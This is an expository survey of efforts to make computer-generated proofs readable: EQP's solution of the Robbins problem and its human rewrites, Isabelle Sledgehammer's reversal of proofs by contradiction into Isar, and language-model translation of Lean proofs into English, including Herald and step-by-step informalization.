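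The proof is difficult because one cannot assume that n(n(x)) = x, so negations accumulate without cancelling. With that assumption, the proof would be very short. Substituting n(x) for x in Robbins's equation, applying n to both sides and cancelling the double negations would give Huntington's equation.

### Winker's reduction

Steve Winker heard of the problem in 1979 and, at Larry Wos's suggestion, looked for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Argonne's provers easily showed that strong conditions, such as x + x = x for every x, are enough. Winker then proved by hand, with some insight from the provers' searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains at least one pair of elements C and D with C + D = C. The weaker condition n(C + D) = n(C) is also enough.

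For sets, C + D = C means only that D lies inside C, and such pairs are common. Winker reached these conditions in stages, and *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, 1996) presents them as a chain of lemmas. The first assumes a C with C + C = C. The second assumes C + D = C and uses the first, and the third assumes n(C + D) = n(C) and uses the second. After this, a solution needed only a way to construct a suitable pair in any Robbins algebra.

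### What EQP found

EQP handles only equations. It works mainly by taking two equations it already has, finding values of the variables that make one side of the first match part of the second, and replacing that part with the other side of the first. It treats sums that differ only in order or grouping as the same, so it needs no separate steps to apply the first two laws. McCune gave it Robbins's equation and the denial of Winker's condition, and it searched for a contradiction.

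EQP found the proof after fourteen searches with different settings, each lasting several days. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, as McCune reports in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996). Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, report that EQP generated 49,548 equations in that run, from about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting. The proof uses hardly any of these equations, and *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* gives its length as 17 steps, later cut to eight.

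EQP produced several proofs. The October 1996 proof establishes Winker's second condition, n(C + D) = n(C). McCune used another for his 1997 journal article, which establishes the first condition. Dean and Naibo describe a 13-line derivation of the first condition, with C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x).

The opening of this later proof is easy enough to follow. EQP starts from Robbins's equation in the form

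```
(1)  n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y
```

Now put x + y for x, and n(n(x) + y) for y. The left side becomes the negation of a sum of two terms. The first of these is the left side of (1) again, so it equals y, and what remains is

```
(2)  n(n(n(n(x) + y) + x + y) + y) = n(n(x) + y)
```

Another move of the same kind, using (2) inside (1), gives

```
(3)  n(n(n(n(x) + y) + x + y + y) + n(n(x) + y)) = y
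```

Three moves later the proof has reached this, up to the order of the terms in each sum:

```
(4)  n(n(u+n(y+z))+n(u+z+n(z+n(y+z)+n(n(x)+y)+n(x+y+y+n(n(x)+y))))) = u
```

Line (4) has eleven negations, and the last x sits inside six of them. A patient reader can check the line but can't see why anyone would want to derive it. Read as a statement about sets, (4) is true and unremarkable, like every other line of the proof, so its meaning doesn't indicate that it brings the proof closer to its goal.

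EQP's search did not supply a reason for the steps either. Dean and Naibo point out that the order of the search was determined by general settings, such as limits on the length of equations, and not by anything specific to Boolean algebras. They class the method as brute force, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likewise lists it under exhaustive symbolic search. In *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025), Buzzard objects to the term "brute force" for a later prover of the same general kind, because such systems are far cleverer. The dispute matters little to a reader of the proof, since even clever pruning leaves no record of why a step was worth taking.

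EQP's proof had to be rewritten before it could be independently checked, because EQP couldn't write out its reasoning in enough detail. McCune used the proof to guide a related prover, Otter, which spells out every change of order and grouping. A simple checking program then accepted Otter's longer version.

### Dahn's revision

People soon tried to make the proof readable. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) cites an unpublished "anthropomorphized version" by Stanley Burris from about 1997. Bernd Dahn's revision, which Buzzard describes as a seven-page simplification, appeared in the *Journal of Algebra* in 1998. Grabowski's *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001), a formalization for the proof assistant Mizar, shows the structure of Dahn's proof in a section that follows it.

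The most useful change is an abbreviation, δ(x, y) for n(n(x) + y). This expression occurs twice in line (2) and twice in line (3). For sets, it is the part of x that lies outside y. Robbins's equation becomes

```
δ(x + y, δ(x, y)) = y
```

In words, removing the part of x outside y from the union of x and y leaves y. The equation can also be used to derive new equations, since δ(a, b) = c implies δ(a + b, c) = b.

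Dahn's next abbreviation is x0 for δ(x, x), which is x with itself removed. In a Boolean algebra this would be the empty set, but at this stage nobody may assume so. The elements x1, x2, x3 and x4 are x0 with one, two, three or four copies of x added. Starting from δ(x, x) = x0, the rule gives three short lemmas in a row:

```
δ(x + x, x0) = x
δ(x2, x) = x0
δ(x3, x0) = x
```

More lemmas of this size follow. Near the end, the proof introduces a larger expression, β(x) = n(x1 + x3) + x + n(x3). Two separate calculations show that δ(β(x), x) equals both n(x3) and n(x1 + x3). Hence n(x3 + x1) = n(x3), which is Winker's second condition with C = x3 and D = x1.

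The revised proof still appears to be EQP's argument, in the sense that the main constructions and the way to the conclusion survive, although the steps have changed. In the opening, substituting x for y turns EQP's line (2) into δ(x2, x) = x0 and line (3) into δ(x3, x0) = x, so two of Dahn's lemmas are special cases of lines that EQP found. The revision also ends at the condition that EQP reached in October 1996. EQP's later proof derives general equations in several variables and specializes them afterwards, whereas the version in Grabowski's formalization turns to a single variable x almost at once.

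Dahn chose the lemmas by judgement. Programs for lemma extraction now partly automate this task. The choice of lemmas helps the reader more than the shorter formulas do. The reader can remember a lemma as short as δ(x3, x0) = x and forget how it was derived.

### Kauffman's notation

The mathematician Louis Kauffman changed the notation itself. In Kauffman's *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics, Logic and Laws of Form*, a box around an expression means "not", and two expressions side by side mean "or". Square brackets can stand in for the boxes. In this notation, EQP's first three lines become

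```
(1)  [[[x]y][xy]] = y
(2)  [[[[x]y]xy]y] = [[x]y]
(3)  [[[[x]y]xyy][[x]y]] = y
```

The plus signs are gone. Boxes drawn on a page also have no fixed order or grouping, so the reader gets the first two laws for free, much as EQP did. The piece that Dahn calls δ(x, y) is now the shape [[x]y], which the eye picks out quickly. Even the left side of line (4) shrinks from 62 symbols to 37:

```
(4)  [[u[yz]][uz[z[yz][[x]y][xyy[[x]y]]]]] = u
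```

That is shorter, but still hard to read. The notation can also mislead readers who know ordinary box algebra, where a double box around an expression may be erased by the law of double negation. They can't assume that law here, because the problem is easy once it is assumed.

Changing the notation alone leaves the argument the same, since each of EQP's equations has exactly one counterpart in boxes. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, also fills in the details of the computer's proof to show that people can understand it. Kauffman holds that a change of notation can matter as much as a change of language, and that in this case it gives people access to mathematics that only computers could reach before. On this view, someone who reworks the proof learns to find their way around the subject, as well as gaining assurance that the theorem is true.

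### Following a proof and knowing why it works

McCune's own assessment was less enthusiastic. The *Robbins equation* article, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics adapted from a text by McCune, concedes that mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully and gained little insight into the problem. It adds that every proof known in 2000 was based on EQP's. A writer at that time could therefore hardly have substituted a more familiar argument.

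Michael Kinyon similarly concedes that "humanized" is a stretch in the title *Humanized Prover9 proof of 650 =⇒ xy = x*. The text presents a more recent proof that one equation implies another, found by Prover9, a later prover of McCune's. "Humanized" means only that a suitably patient person can follow the steps, and Kinyon sees no larger ideas in them. Tao (2025) discussed the text as a possible halfway stage between the prover's output and a proof in Lean.

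Kauffman and McCune are probably both right. With δ, a reader can see that much of the proof applies one rule repeatedly, which is hard to notice in EQP's lines. But the revision still doesn't explain why one should have expected the expression β(x) to work, or why Robbins's equation should imply all the Boolean laws.

Winker's part of the solution comes closest to an explanation, because it reduces a claim about all elements to the existence of one pair. The proof does not strictly need it. McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem* reports that EQP later derived Huntington's equation directly, in the same search that produced the proof for the journal. Yet Veroff (2002) observed in *Robbins Algebra* that presentations had continued to use the series of separate results.

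Two of the readable versions have been turned back into machine-checked proofs. Allen Mann wrote a 14-page account of the computer's proof, and *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Wampler-Doty, 2026) follows it to formalize the theorem in Isabelle. Dahn's version was formalized in Mizar. These checks show that the rewritten arguments are sound, though a sound argument of a different kind would also have passed.

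All this work depended on the proof being short. Buzzard contrasts it with a proof of a theorem about algebraic structures called Bruck loops, which the prover Waldmeister produced in 2012 and which has more than 30,000 lines. Written out so that a person could follow any single step, it fills just over 1,000 pages, and Buzzard is sure nobody would read them all. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is far longer, going by the length Hindustan Times reported.

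## Isabelle: turning proofs by contradiction into direct ones

Many automated provers work as EQP did on the Robbins problem: they assume the goal is false and search for a contradiction. Users of the proof assistant Isabelle can run several of them at once through Sledgehammer, a tool included with it. Sledgehammer picks hundreds of possibly useful facts from Isabelle's libraries, translates them and the current goal into the provers' languages, and waits for a prover to find a contradiction. Few people would want to read the resulting proof, but Sledgehammer's developers found a mechanical way to turn it into a direct one.

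### A proof in one line

Most of the time, users never see the prover's proof. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, the provers' output was hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so the developers took only the list of library theorems from it. Sledgehammer hands this list to `metis`, a weaker prover inside Isabelle whose steps all go through the kernel, and `metis` looks for a proof of its own. Take the theorem that X is the union of Y and Z exactly when X is the smallest set containing both. Here the user gets this line:

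```isabelle
by (metis equalityI Un_least Un_upper1 Un_upper2)
```

The line names four lemmas without showing how they fit together. It may not match the external prover's argument, because `metis` may combine the same lemmas differently. Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs* that `metis` has to find the proof again whenever Isabelle processes the file, and may run out of time on a hard problem.

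The original plan was for Sledgehammer to produce full proofs in Isar, Isabelle's structured proof language. A procedural proof script, like most of the Lean script for the sum formula, lists tactics and leaves out the goal states. A declarative proof states the intermediate claims, each with a short justification. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) describes how users often write the claims first, then have an automated system prove each one. Isabelle allows both styles, and Isar is the declarative one. A reader can follow an Isar proof on paper, as long as the claims make sense.

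An early prototype by Paulson and Susanto translated the provers' inferences into Isar one by one. For the theorem about unions, it printed six assumptions, starting with "Y ⊆ X or X = Y ∪ Z", and then seven steps leading to a contradiction. The developers shelved the prototype for a time because users disliked such proofs, Isabelle often could not read them back, and the single line above proved the theorem in milliseconds.

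### Reversing the steps

Blanchette (2013), in *Redirecting Proofs by Contradiction*, gives a small example of the method that later made Isar output usable. The tail of a list xs, written `tl xs`, is what remains after removing the first element, and the tail of the empty list `[]` is again `[]`. The goal is to show that the tail is never longer than the list. The prover Vampire assumed the opposite and needed five inferences, given here in simplified notation:

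```
Assume:  length (tl xs) > length xs
1.  drop (length xs) (tl xs) ≠ []
2.  tl (drop (length xs) xs) ≠ []
3.  for every u,  xs @ u ≠ xs  or  tl u ≠ []
4.  tl [] ≠ []
5.  contradiction
```

`drop n` removes the first `n` elements of a list, and `@` joins two lists. Line 1 holds because a list with more than `n` elements still has some left after the first `n` are removed. Line 2 swaps the two operations. Line 3 holds because if `xs @ u` equals `xs`, then `u` is what remains of `xs` after dropping all its elements. Line 4 substitutes the empty list for `u` and contradicts the definition of the tail.

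Since the theorem is true, the assumption and the four lines after it are all false. A reader who has worked through them can't keep any of them. The remedy is contraposition, which replaces "if P, then Q" by "if not Q, then not P". Applying it to each inference and reversing their order gives a direct proof, here in the same simplified notation:

```
1.  tl [] = []
2.  for some u,  xs @ u = xs  and  tl u = []
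3.  tl (drop (length xs) xs) = []
4.  drop (length xs) (tl xs) = []
5.  length (tl xs) ≤ length xs
```

In Isar, each claim also has a keyword and a justification. The fourth, for example, begins with `hence`, which marks a claim that uses the previous line, and ends with `by (metis drop_tl)`, where `drop_tl` is the library fact about swapping the two operations. The proof still has five inferences and uses the same five facts, but now every line is true. It is still odd because it takes a detour through `drop`, which, as Blanchette says, a human would most likely avoid. A human would simply observe that removing an element shortens a list by one, and that an empty list stays as it is.

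In most machine proofs, only some of the steps depend on the negated goal. Blanchette calls these steps tainted. The others follow from library facts alone and can stay as they are. Such proofs are confusing largely because the reader has to remember which lines are theorems and which follow from a false assumption. The program marks the tainted steps and reverses only those.

Reversal produces a case distinction when a step combines two tainted claims. Suppose the goal is G, and the prover's proof has the five inferences on the left:

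| Proof by contradiction | After reversal |
|---|---|
| Library facts give A. | Library facts give A. |
| A and a library fact give B. | A and a library fact give B. |
| Not-G and A give not-P. | P and A give G. |
| Not-G and B give not-Q. | Q and B give G. |
| Not-P and not-Q contradict each other. | P or Q holds. |

The direct proof establishes A and B, then "P or Q", and derives G in each of the two cases. It needs one extra inference to join the cases.

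In longer proofs, both cases may lead to the same intermediate claim R, with many steps still needed to reach G. Finishing each case separately would print those steps twice, and repeated splits could make the proof grow exponentially, as sometimes happened with an earlier prototype. The algorithm therefore includes in each case only the steps specific to it, then closes the cases, states what they jointly established, and continues from there. Apart from the extra inferences for joining cases, the direct proof has exactly as many inferences as the original. Blanchette reports that the algorithm easily handles proofs with thousands of inferences.

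### Types, tests and merged steps

The reversed proof still has to become text that Isabelle accepts. Smolka and Blanchette, in *Robust, Semi-Intelligible Isabelle Proofs from ATP Proofs*, explain that Isabelle can misread formulas it has printed. Without further information, it assigns the numbers in 2 + 2 = 4 an arbitrary type with a plus sign, for which the equation need not hold. Declaring a single 2 to be an integer fixes this. Labelling every part of every formula with its type would also work, but would make even `xs = ys` unreadable. The program therefore strips out all the types, has Isabelle infer the most general ones, and compares these with the originals to find what is missing. It then starts from all possible labels and repeatedly removes the most cumbersome redundant one until every remaining label is necessary. Stevens (2026), in *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*,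 reports running into unfortunate behaviour while testing this algorithm.

Sledgehammer tests and times each step of a proof before showing it to the user. If `metis` is slow or fails, other Isabelle methods may do better, such as one for linear arithmetic. A mistake in the reversal would normally show up as a step that Isabelle can't prove. The English text of the rule-based translators has no comparable safeguard. The test isn't complete, because it works on the formulas in memory and doesn't read the printed text back in.

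Sledgehammer also shortens the proof, as language models now do for Lean. It looks for a claim that only one later step uses, and tries to prove that step without stating the claim. Blanchette and colleagues accept the merged step if it takes at most 50% longer than the two original steps together (20% in the 2013 version). They chose speed as the criterion because it can be measured precisely, whereas intelligibility is "in the eye of the beholder". Users who want more detail can limit the merging.

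One of their examples shows the risk. A type has two values, On and Off, a function `flip` exchanges them, and the goal is that flip x never equals x. Vampire's output has 26 lines. Removing the bookkeeping leaves six, reversal turns these into five, and merging leaves two. The first states that flip Off differs from Off, and the second is the goal. A person would probably have treated On and Off as separate cases, which is the only idea in the proof. The merged version states neither the case distinction nor the case of On. Both are absorbed into the last step, where only the lemma names in the justification hint at them.

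### How many proofs Sledgehammer rebuilt

Blanchette and colleagues tested the translation on 2,461 goals from existing Isabelle files. They gave seven provers 30 seconds for each goal and got 7,893 proofs in total. For 7,734 of these, one of Isabelle's own methods redid the proof in a single line within two seconds. Isar output rebuilt 104 of the other 159. A user could accept the remaining 55 only by trusting the external prover.

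The 104 proofs are 1.3% of the total but about two thirds of those that the one-line method missed. This gain is useful to people who want their goals proved, but it is weaker evidence about readability, because the experiment generated Isar text only where a single line had failed and counted successes without testing the results on readers.

Only one worked example gives figures for length and time. It comes from Wampler-Doty's Isabelle formalization of the Robbins theorem, and the goal is to derive x + n(x) = n(x) + n(n(x)) from Huntington's three equations. The prover Waldmeister found a proof, but `metis` failed to find one within three seconds and, according to Blanchette and colleagues, would have failed even with several minutes. The Isar version had 54 steps, which Isabelle replayed in 1.33 seconds. Merging steps reduced it to 29 and saved nearly half a second. So a longer proof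 can be much quicker to check than a one-line one, because `metis` doesn't have to do the search. This Isar proof isn't pleasant to read, however, because it applies the same three equations over and over.

Isar output is still a fallback. *Hammering Away*, the user's guide to Sledgehammer (Blanchette, 2025), still marks the feature as experimental, though it notes that the feature can give more readable and faster proofs. Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025) ran a newer version of Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*. Provers found proofs for 3,373 of them, and Sledgehammer resorted to Isar for 37.

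### What the reversal preserves

The reversal itself loses very little. Each inference has one counterpart that relies on the same library facts, and contraposing again would restore the original. It seems more sensible to say that reversal keeps the argument and changes the order of the steps than to say that it produces a different argument. The way a proof reaches its conclusion could be considered part of the argument, but if changing that were enough to make the argument different, almost any rewriting of a proof by contradiction would do so. Any test for whether two proofs are the same still has to settle how much direction matters.

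However, the change of direction makes it harder to see where the proof is going, a fault many textbook proofs share. Vampire's proof about lists started from the negated goal, so each line was at least related to what had to be proved. The direct version opens with the fact that the tail of the empty list is empty, which gives the reader no hint of the goal.

The later processing weakens the correspondence more. Sledgehammer drops unnecessary facts, and methods such as `auto` may use library facts that the text doesn't name. Merging removes intermediate claims. As a result, most but not all of the facts and their dependencies survive.

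Blanchette and colleagues call the results "semi-intelligible", and their examples from real Isabelle files support this. Some are quite good. In a proof about regular algebras, the reversal produced a block that assumes n + 1 ≠ i, with a final step outside the block that covers the remaining case. This matches, by accident, a familiar human device: a mathematician would have written "we may assume without loss of generality that n + 1 ≠ i". Another proof, about a property of sets of clauses, is hard to follow because the text doesn't explain that the function `mm` picks an element of one set that is missing from another.

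The oddest example is a proof about multisets. One of its intermediate claims is that n − n is less than the length of a non-empty list, or else n < n. This is true, but it is hard to imagine a person writing it down. Blanchette put the proof into the library unchanged, then discovered a month later that Sledgehammer could also prove the same goal in one line. Readers can't tell from a clear layout and true statements which statements matter, or whether the whole route was necessary.

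Some people enjoy these texts anyway. One user remarked that "Reading a proof that nobody wrote [is] a very nice sensation."

Bartl and colleagues offer a more modest aid, which keeps the one-line proof but shows which values `metis` put into each library fact. Take an ordering with a least element ⊥ and a greatest element ⊤, and suppose that ⊥ is not less than ⊤. Sledgehammer proves that any two elements a and b are then equal, using the facts that nothing lies above ⊤ and that every element other than ⊥ lies above ⊥. The reason is hard to see from these facts alone, but it helps to know that `metis` applied the second one to ⊤, a and b. For ⊤ it gives ⊥ = ⊤. Since nothing lies above ⊤, neither a nor b lies above ⊥, so both equal ⊥.

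The reader still has to assemble the argument, but from far fewer parts than a full Isar proof contains. By default, Isabelle shows these values only when the plain one-line proof fails, because most users prefer the shorter line. The values come from the proof that `metis` found. They help explain why the goal follows from the listed facts, but the external prover may have proved it differently.

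## Language models that translate textbook and library proofs

Language models write fluent mathematical prose and can identify, at least roughly, which steps a reader wants to see. Rule-based translators had trouble with both. But the models' training data also contain many textbook proofs. Unlike a program with fixed rules, a model that receives a Lean proof of a well-known theorem may therefore write out a proof it has memorized instead of translating the one it was given.

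### Statements before proofs

The first tests of language models on informalization covered only the statements of theorems. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) collected 371 undergraduate exercises and tested models on translating their statements between English and Lean in both directions. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced correct English for 62.3% of the statements but correct Lean for only 13.4%. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (Jiang, Li and Jamnik, 2023) then used GPT-4 to translate 332,000 statements from the Isabelle and Lean libraries into English. The resulting collection, MMA, was intended as training data for translating English into formal statements.

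Jiang and colleagues argue that translating informal mathematics into a formal language is harder than the reverse because formal languages are more precise. One can write informally that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0 add up to 3, but the formal version must also state that the two roots are different, or the claim is false. A translator into a formal language has to supply such details, which are already in the formal text and may be dropped when translating the other way.

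The English in MMA still contains mistakes. In one Isabelle lemma, GPT-4 translated the type `eint` as the "extended integers", which usually means the integers together with plus and minus infinity. In that file, the type includes plus infinity but not minus infinity. It records how many times a prime divides a number, and it needs plus infinity because a prime divides 0 any number of times. The translation reads well, so only a reader who looked up the definition would notice the mistake.

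Whole proofs are harder to translate, and early attempts were crude. *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) prompts GPT-4 with six sample translations, followed by a complete Mathlib proof to translate into English. The first sample pairs the formal statement of a theorem about groups with an English statement but includes no proof in either language, so a model that copied this pattern would leave out the proof.

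### Herald: supplying what the script leaves out

In *Herald*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a more careful method to translate about 44,000 Mathlib proofs and far more statements. They thought that models made many of their mistakes because a piece of Lean code contains too little context, so their program Lean-jixia extracts the missing context from the library. For a statement, this includes its full name, the types of its variables, any comment its writer left, nearby statements in the file, and the definitions and theorems it depends on.

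When a theorem used a definition that had not yet been translated into English, the model often made one up. Gao and colleagues therefore use the dependency graph to sort all statements into levels, so that each depends only on statements at lower levels, and translate from the lowest level up. By the time the model reaches a theorem about the p-adic norm (a way of measuring numbers by their divisibility by a prime p), the prompt can include an English definition of that norm. The prompt also includes the most similar of 1,000 hand-annotated theorems and more than a dozen style rules. Five doctoral students in mathematics developed these rules over six rounds by reading sample translations and noting what was wrong with them.

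For proofs, Gao and colleagues use only tactic scripts, because a proof written directly as a term tends to be a string of theorem names. Lean-jixia extracts the goal states before and after each tactic, and human annotators wrote an explanation of how each type of tactic advances a proof. The model translates the script line by line, then combines the lines into a continuous proof, where it may change the order but not the logic. Many scripts work backwards, reducing A to B by one theorem and then proving B by another, so Gao and colleagues prompt the model to derive B first and then A. Sledgehammer also reverses proofs, but Isabelle checks the reversed proof.

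One example in Herald is the theorem that the exponential function has derivative exp(x) at x. The Lean script first restates this as the claim that the difference exp(x + h) − exp(x) − h·exp(x) becomes negligible compared with h as h tends to 0. It then restricts h to |h| < 1 and uses a library lemma to show that the difference is at most |exp(x)|·|h|². This proves the claim because h² is negligible compared with h. The English proof follows the same steps. It even keeps a line proving that 1 < 2, which Lean needs to compare h with h², without an explanation of its purpose.

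Gao and colleagues compare this with an older dataset, Open Bootstrapped Theorems, for which a model wrote an English proof first and then distributed it over the Lean script as comments. In the comments for the same theorem, the model argues that the exponential function is Lipschitz continuous near x, meaning that |exp(x) − exp(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|, and concludes that it is differentiable. The Lean code beside the comments doesn't use this argument. The conclusion also doesn't follow, since the absolute value function on the real line is Lipschitz continuous but has no derivative at 0. The model's substitution of a different proof is easy to spot here because that proof is wrong, but a correct textbook proof would have attracted much less suspicion.

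The other examples are more mixed. To show that the p-adic norm of p is less than 1, Herald's proof correctly gives the norm as 1/p, then takes three paragraphs to explain why 1/p < 1. The older dataset's proof gives the norm as p⁻ᵖ and concludes that it is greater than 1. In a theorem about binary trees, Herald's formulas still contain the Lean name `treesOfNumNodesEq`, although the prompt forbids such names. Gao and colleagues suspect that the translated statement already contained the name and that the model kept it in the proof for consistency. If so, translating from the bottom up carries forward flaws in earlier translations as well as useful definitions.

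Another problem is that goal states show a tactic's result but not how the tactic reached it. For example, one theorem states that splitting a matrix into two blocks of columns and rejoining them gives the original matrix. Its one-line Lean proof takes an arbitrary entry, distinguishes the two blocks, and calls `simp` on both cases. Herald's final text explains each case using the definitions of splitting and joining. The explanation is plausible, but the model had to infer the reasons because the `simp` call names no definition or lemma.

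Gao and colleagues offer only these four comparisons with the older dataset as evidence of the proofs' quality, and they report no accuracy rate. They state that translating line by line ensures that the prose reflects the formal proof's strategy. The method makes this likely, but four proofs out of 44,000 are little evidence for so strong a claim.

The percentages in the paper measure how well a model trained on the data translates English statements into Lean. Lean first checks whether the output is well formed. A second model then translates it back into English, and a third compares the result with the original. Human experts looked at 151 statements that had passed both tests and found 101 correct, 24 with minor errors and 26 with major ones. One of the 26 contained only comments discussing the exercise and no theorem, so Lean had nothing to reject, and the comparing model accepted it.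 *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that repeating the automatic scoring on miniF2F, a set of contest problems, gave 97%, but a manual check of the same translations gave 67%.

The second model in this test translates Lean code into English, and it makes mistakes. One exercise in a topology textbook by Munkres asks for a proof that every closed subspace of a normal space is normal. A faulty Lean version claimed instead that any space Y with a continuous map into a normal space X is normal. The model's English translation began by introducing a closed subset S of X and ended by asking for a proof that S is normal. Gao and colleagues call this translation correct, but nothing in the Lean code corresponds to S. The Lean theorem is named `munkres_32_1`, so the model may well have recalled the exercise from its number.

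### Templates, premises and a tree of summaries

*Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) also translates proofs step by step but gives the model less freedom at each step. Its running example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to r + r for some r. The script assumes that a = r1 + r1 and b = r2 + r2, derives a + b = (r1 + r2) + (r1 + r2) in three rewriting steps, and concludes that a + b is even.

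Before translating any proof, a language model builds a library of premises by writing a short explanation of every definition and theorem in Lean and Mathlib, starting with the files that depend on no others. When a step cites `Nat.add_comm`, the prompt includes that theorem's explanation, so the model can refer to the commutative law instead of printing the label.

Each step then gets a template with slots. For the opening tactic of the example, the template is "Assume that [hypothesisAfter]. From now on, we will show that [goalsAfter]." The model fills the slots from the goal state, which gives something like "Assume that a = r1 + r1 and b = r2 + r2. From now on, we will show that a + b is even." For the `rw` tactic, the program chooses among several templates according to whether the step rewrites the goal or a hypothesis, and whether it uses theorems, hypotheses or both. People had to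 write all the templates and sample translations for each kind of step, which Hattori and colleagues describe as extremely time-consuming. Miller and Massot's translator has the same bottleneck.

The last stage turns the sentences into a proof. The program arranges them in a tree, with the steps that prove an intermediate claim placed below that claim. In the example, the three rewriting steps are below the equation for a + b. The model first summarizes them into a short proof of that equation, then summarizes that proof and the remaining steps into a proof of the theorem. Larger proofs have more levels, which the model summarizes from the bottom up.

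Hattori and colleagues compare this to a sieve that removes trivial detail at each pass. They point out that a simple proof with few levels gets too few passes and keeps details that a person would omit. Deeply nested steps could have the opposite problem and lose important detail. A step's depth in the tree depends on how someone organized the Lean script, so a clever trick inside a lemma inside another lemma gets more passes than a routine step near the top.

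### How well the pipeline did

Hattori and colleagues tested their method on 17 proofs from the first two sections of a Japanese calculus textbook by Shizuo Miyajima. They formalized the proofs by hand, keeping the original structure, and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate them. The proofs and 21 supporting lemmas had 1,242 steps in total. The first author checked the sentence for every step and assigned each faulty sentence to one category. The table shows the results in percent, with and without the two aids.

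| Aids | Correct | False information | Too little information | Unnecessary content | Lean code left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and premises | 89.05 | 5.15 | 1.50 | 3.87 | 0.40 |
| Templates only | 83.09 | 8.05 | 4.51 | 3.46 | 0.89 |
| Premises only | 53.95 | 2.50 | 18.80 | 24.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 53.22 | 3.54 | 18.44 | 24.48 | 0.32 |

The templates make most of the difference, by preventing the model from omitting information or padding the sentence. The explanations of premises help only when there is a slot for them. False information is more common with templates than without. Hattori and colleagues explain that sentences written without a template mention fewer specific variables, hypotheses and theorems, so they have fewer chances to be wrong. Some Lean code remains in every version, such as `sInf` for an infimum or `x n` for the n-th term of a sequence.

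These proofs average about 33 steps, so a 5% error rate means between one and two false sentences per proof before the summarizing starts. The summary may leave out a false sentence, correct it, or build on it.

To judge the finished proofs, Hattori and colleagues listed the key points of each textbook proof, such as the variables it introduces, its intermediate claims, the theorems it cites and any use of contradiction. The generated proofs captured 87 of the 108 points fully and 11 partly, and the other 10 were missing or wrong. The reported score of 86% counts each partly captured point as half, and counting only full captures would give 81%.

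Hattori and colleagues also tried giving the model all the steps at once instead of summarizing up the tree. The score fell only to 83%, but four of the 17 proofs produced this way contained reasoning absent from the original, serious logical faults, or both. The proofs summarized along the tree had no significant problems of this kind. The score reflects this difference poorly because it rewards a text for including what the textbook includes and deducts nothing for material that the textbook doesn't include. A text could therefore mix in a different argument and lose very little.

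One of the 17 theorems is that the set P of positive real numbers has infimum 0. In the textbook proof, 0 is a lower bound, so inf P ≥ 0. If inf P were positive, half of it would be in P and so would have to be at least inf P, which forces inf P ≤ 0, a contradiction. The version summarized along the tree follows this proof and adds that P is nonempty because it contains 1. In the version without the tree, half of inf P is smaller than inf P, which contradicts inf P being a lower bound. Hattori and colleagues count this as a departure from the original logic, which seems a little strict, since both versions get their contradiction from the same element of P. They also object, more fairly, that this version never properly shows inf P ≥ 0.

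### Translation or recall?

A more basic problem with the 86% is that the formal proofs came from a textbook and kept its structure, and the evaluation compared the output with the same textbook. If the model had ignored the Lean proof and written down the usual argument for inf P = 0, it would still have scored very well. That argument is to note that 0 is a lower bound, assume that the infimum is positive and divide it by two. The model wouldn't even need to have seen Miyajima's book, because first-year calculus books tend to prove such facts in much the same way.

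A simple and useful control would have been to give the model the theorem without any Lean proof and score its output against the same key points. If it got 80%, the formal proof would be contributing little to the score. Hattori and colleagues report no such control, and both methods they compared gave the model the translated steps.

This objection doesn't apply to some of their evidence. In the first evaluation, the evaluator compared each sentence with the tactic it describes, not with the textbook, so the 89% does measure translation. The remark that P is nonempty is also evidence of translation, since it isn't in Miyajima's proof and most likely comes from the Lean version. However, the finished text depends on the summarizing stage, where the model has much more freedom to fall back on a familiar proof. The four faulty proofs suggest that a model may bring in outside reasoning even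 when given every step of the formal proof.

The trial on library proofs could have been a better test. Hattori and colleagues used existing Lean proofs, mostly from Mathlib, that they had not made from a textbook and that had no prose original to compare with. They present four of the results without scoring them.

The first theorem states that for every n there is a prime p with p ≥ n. Mathlib takes p to be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1. The generated proof gives exactly this argument and is pleasant to read. Many textbooks give the same argument, and the Mathlib proof is probably in the model's training data too, so a good account of it is almost no evidence of where the model got it. *AIProver* puts all its Mathlib theorems into the training set and none into the test set because a model might recall them.

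Heron's formula for the area of a triangle is more informative. The prose describes a fraction whose top and bottom are called "numerator" and "denominator", which are the names of two variables in the Lean script, and it takes the trouble to show that the numerator isn't negative. Nobody would recall that from a textbook. The model was clearly working from the Lean proof, though it did so rather badly. It swaps the sides a and b, which is harmless because the formula treats them alike. It says that 2ab is nonnegative because it appears multiplied by a sine, when the real reason is that a and b are lengths. It also never states the identity that turns the law of cosines into Heron's formula:

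```
(2ab)² − (a² + b² − c²)² = 16·s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)
```

Here s is half the perimeter. Lean deals with this identity in a step that ends with `ring_nf`, a relative of `ring`. The prose mentions only "algebraic equivalences", which makes the most important calculation in the proof look like a routine simplification.

The third example concerns balls in a normed space, which is a vector space with a notion of length. For a radius r other than 0, the interior of the closed ball around x is the open ball with the same radius. The generated text states this for any metric space, meaning any set with a distance, and omits the condition on r. That version is false. In a space of two points at distance 1, the closed ball of radius 1 around either point is the whole space, which is its own interior, but the open ball contains only the centre.

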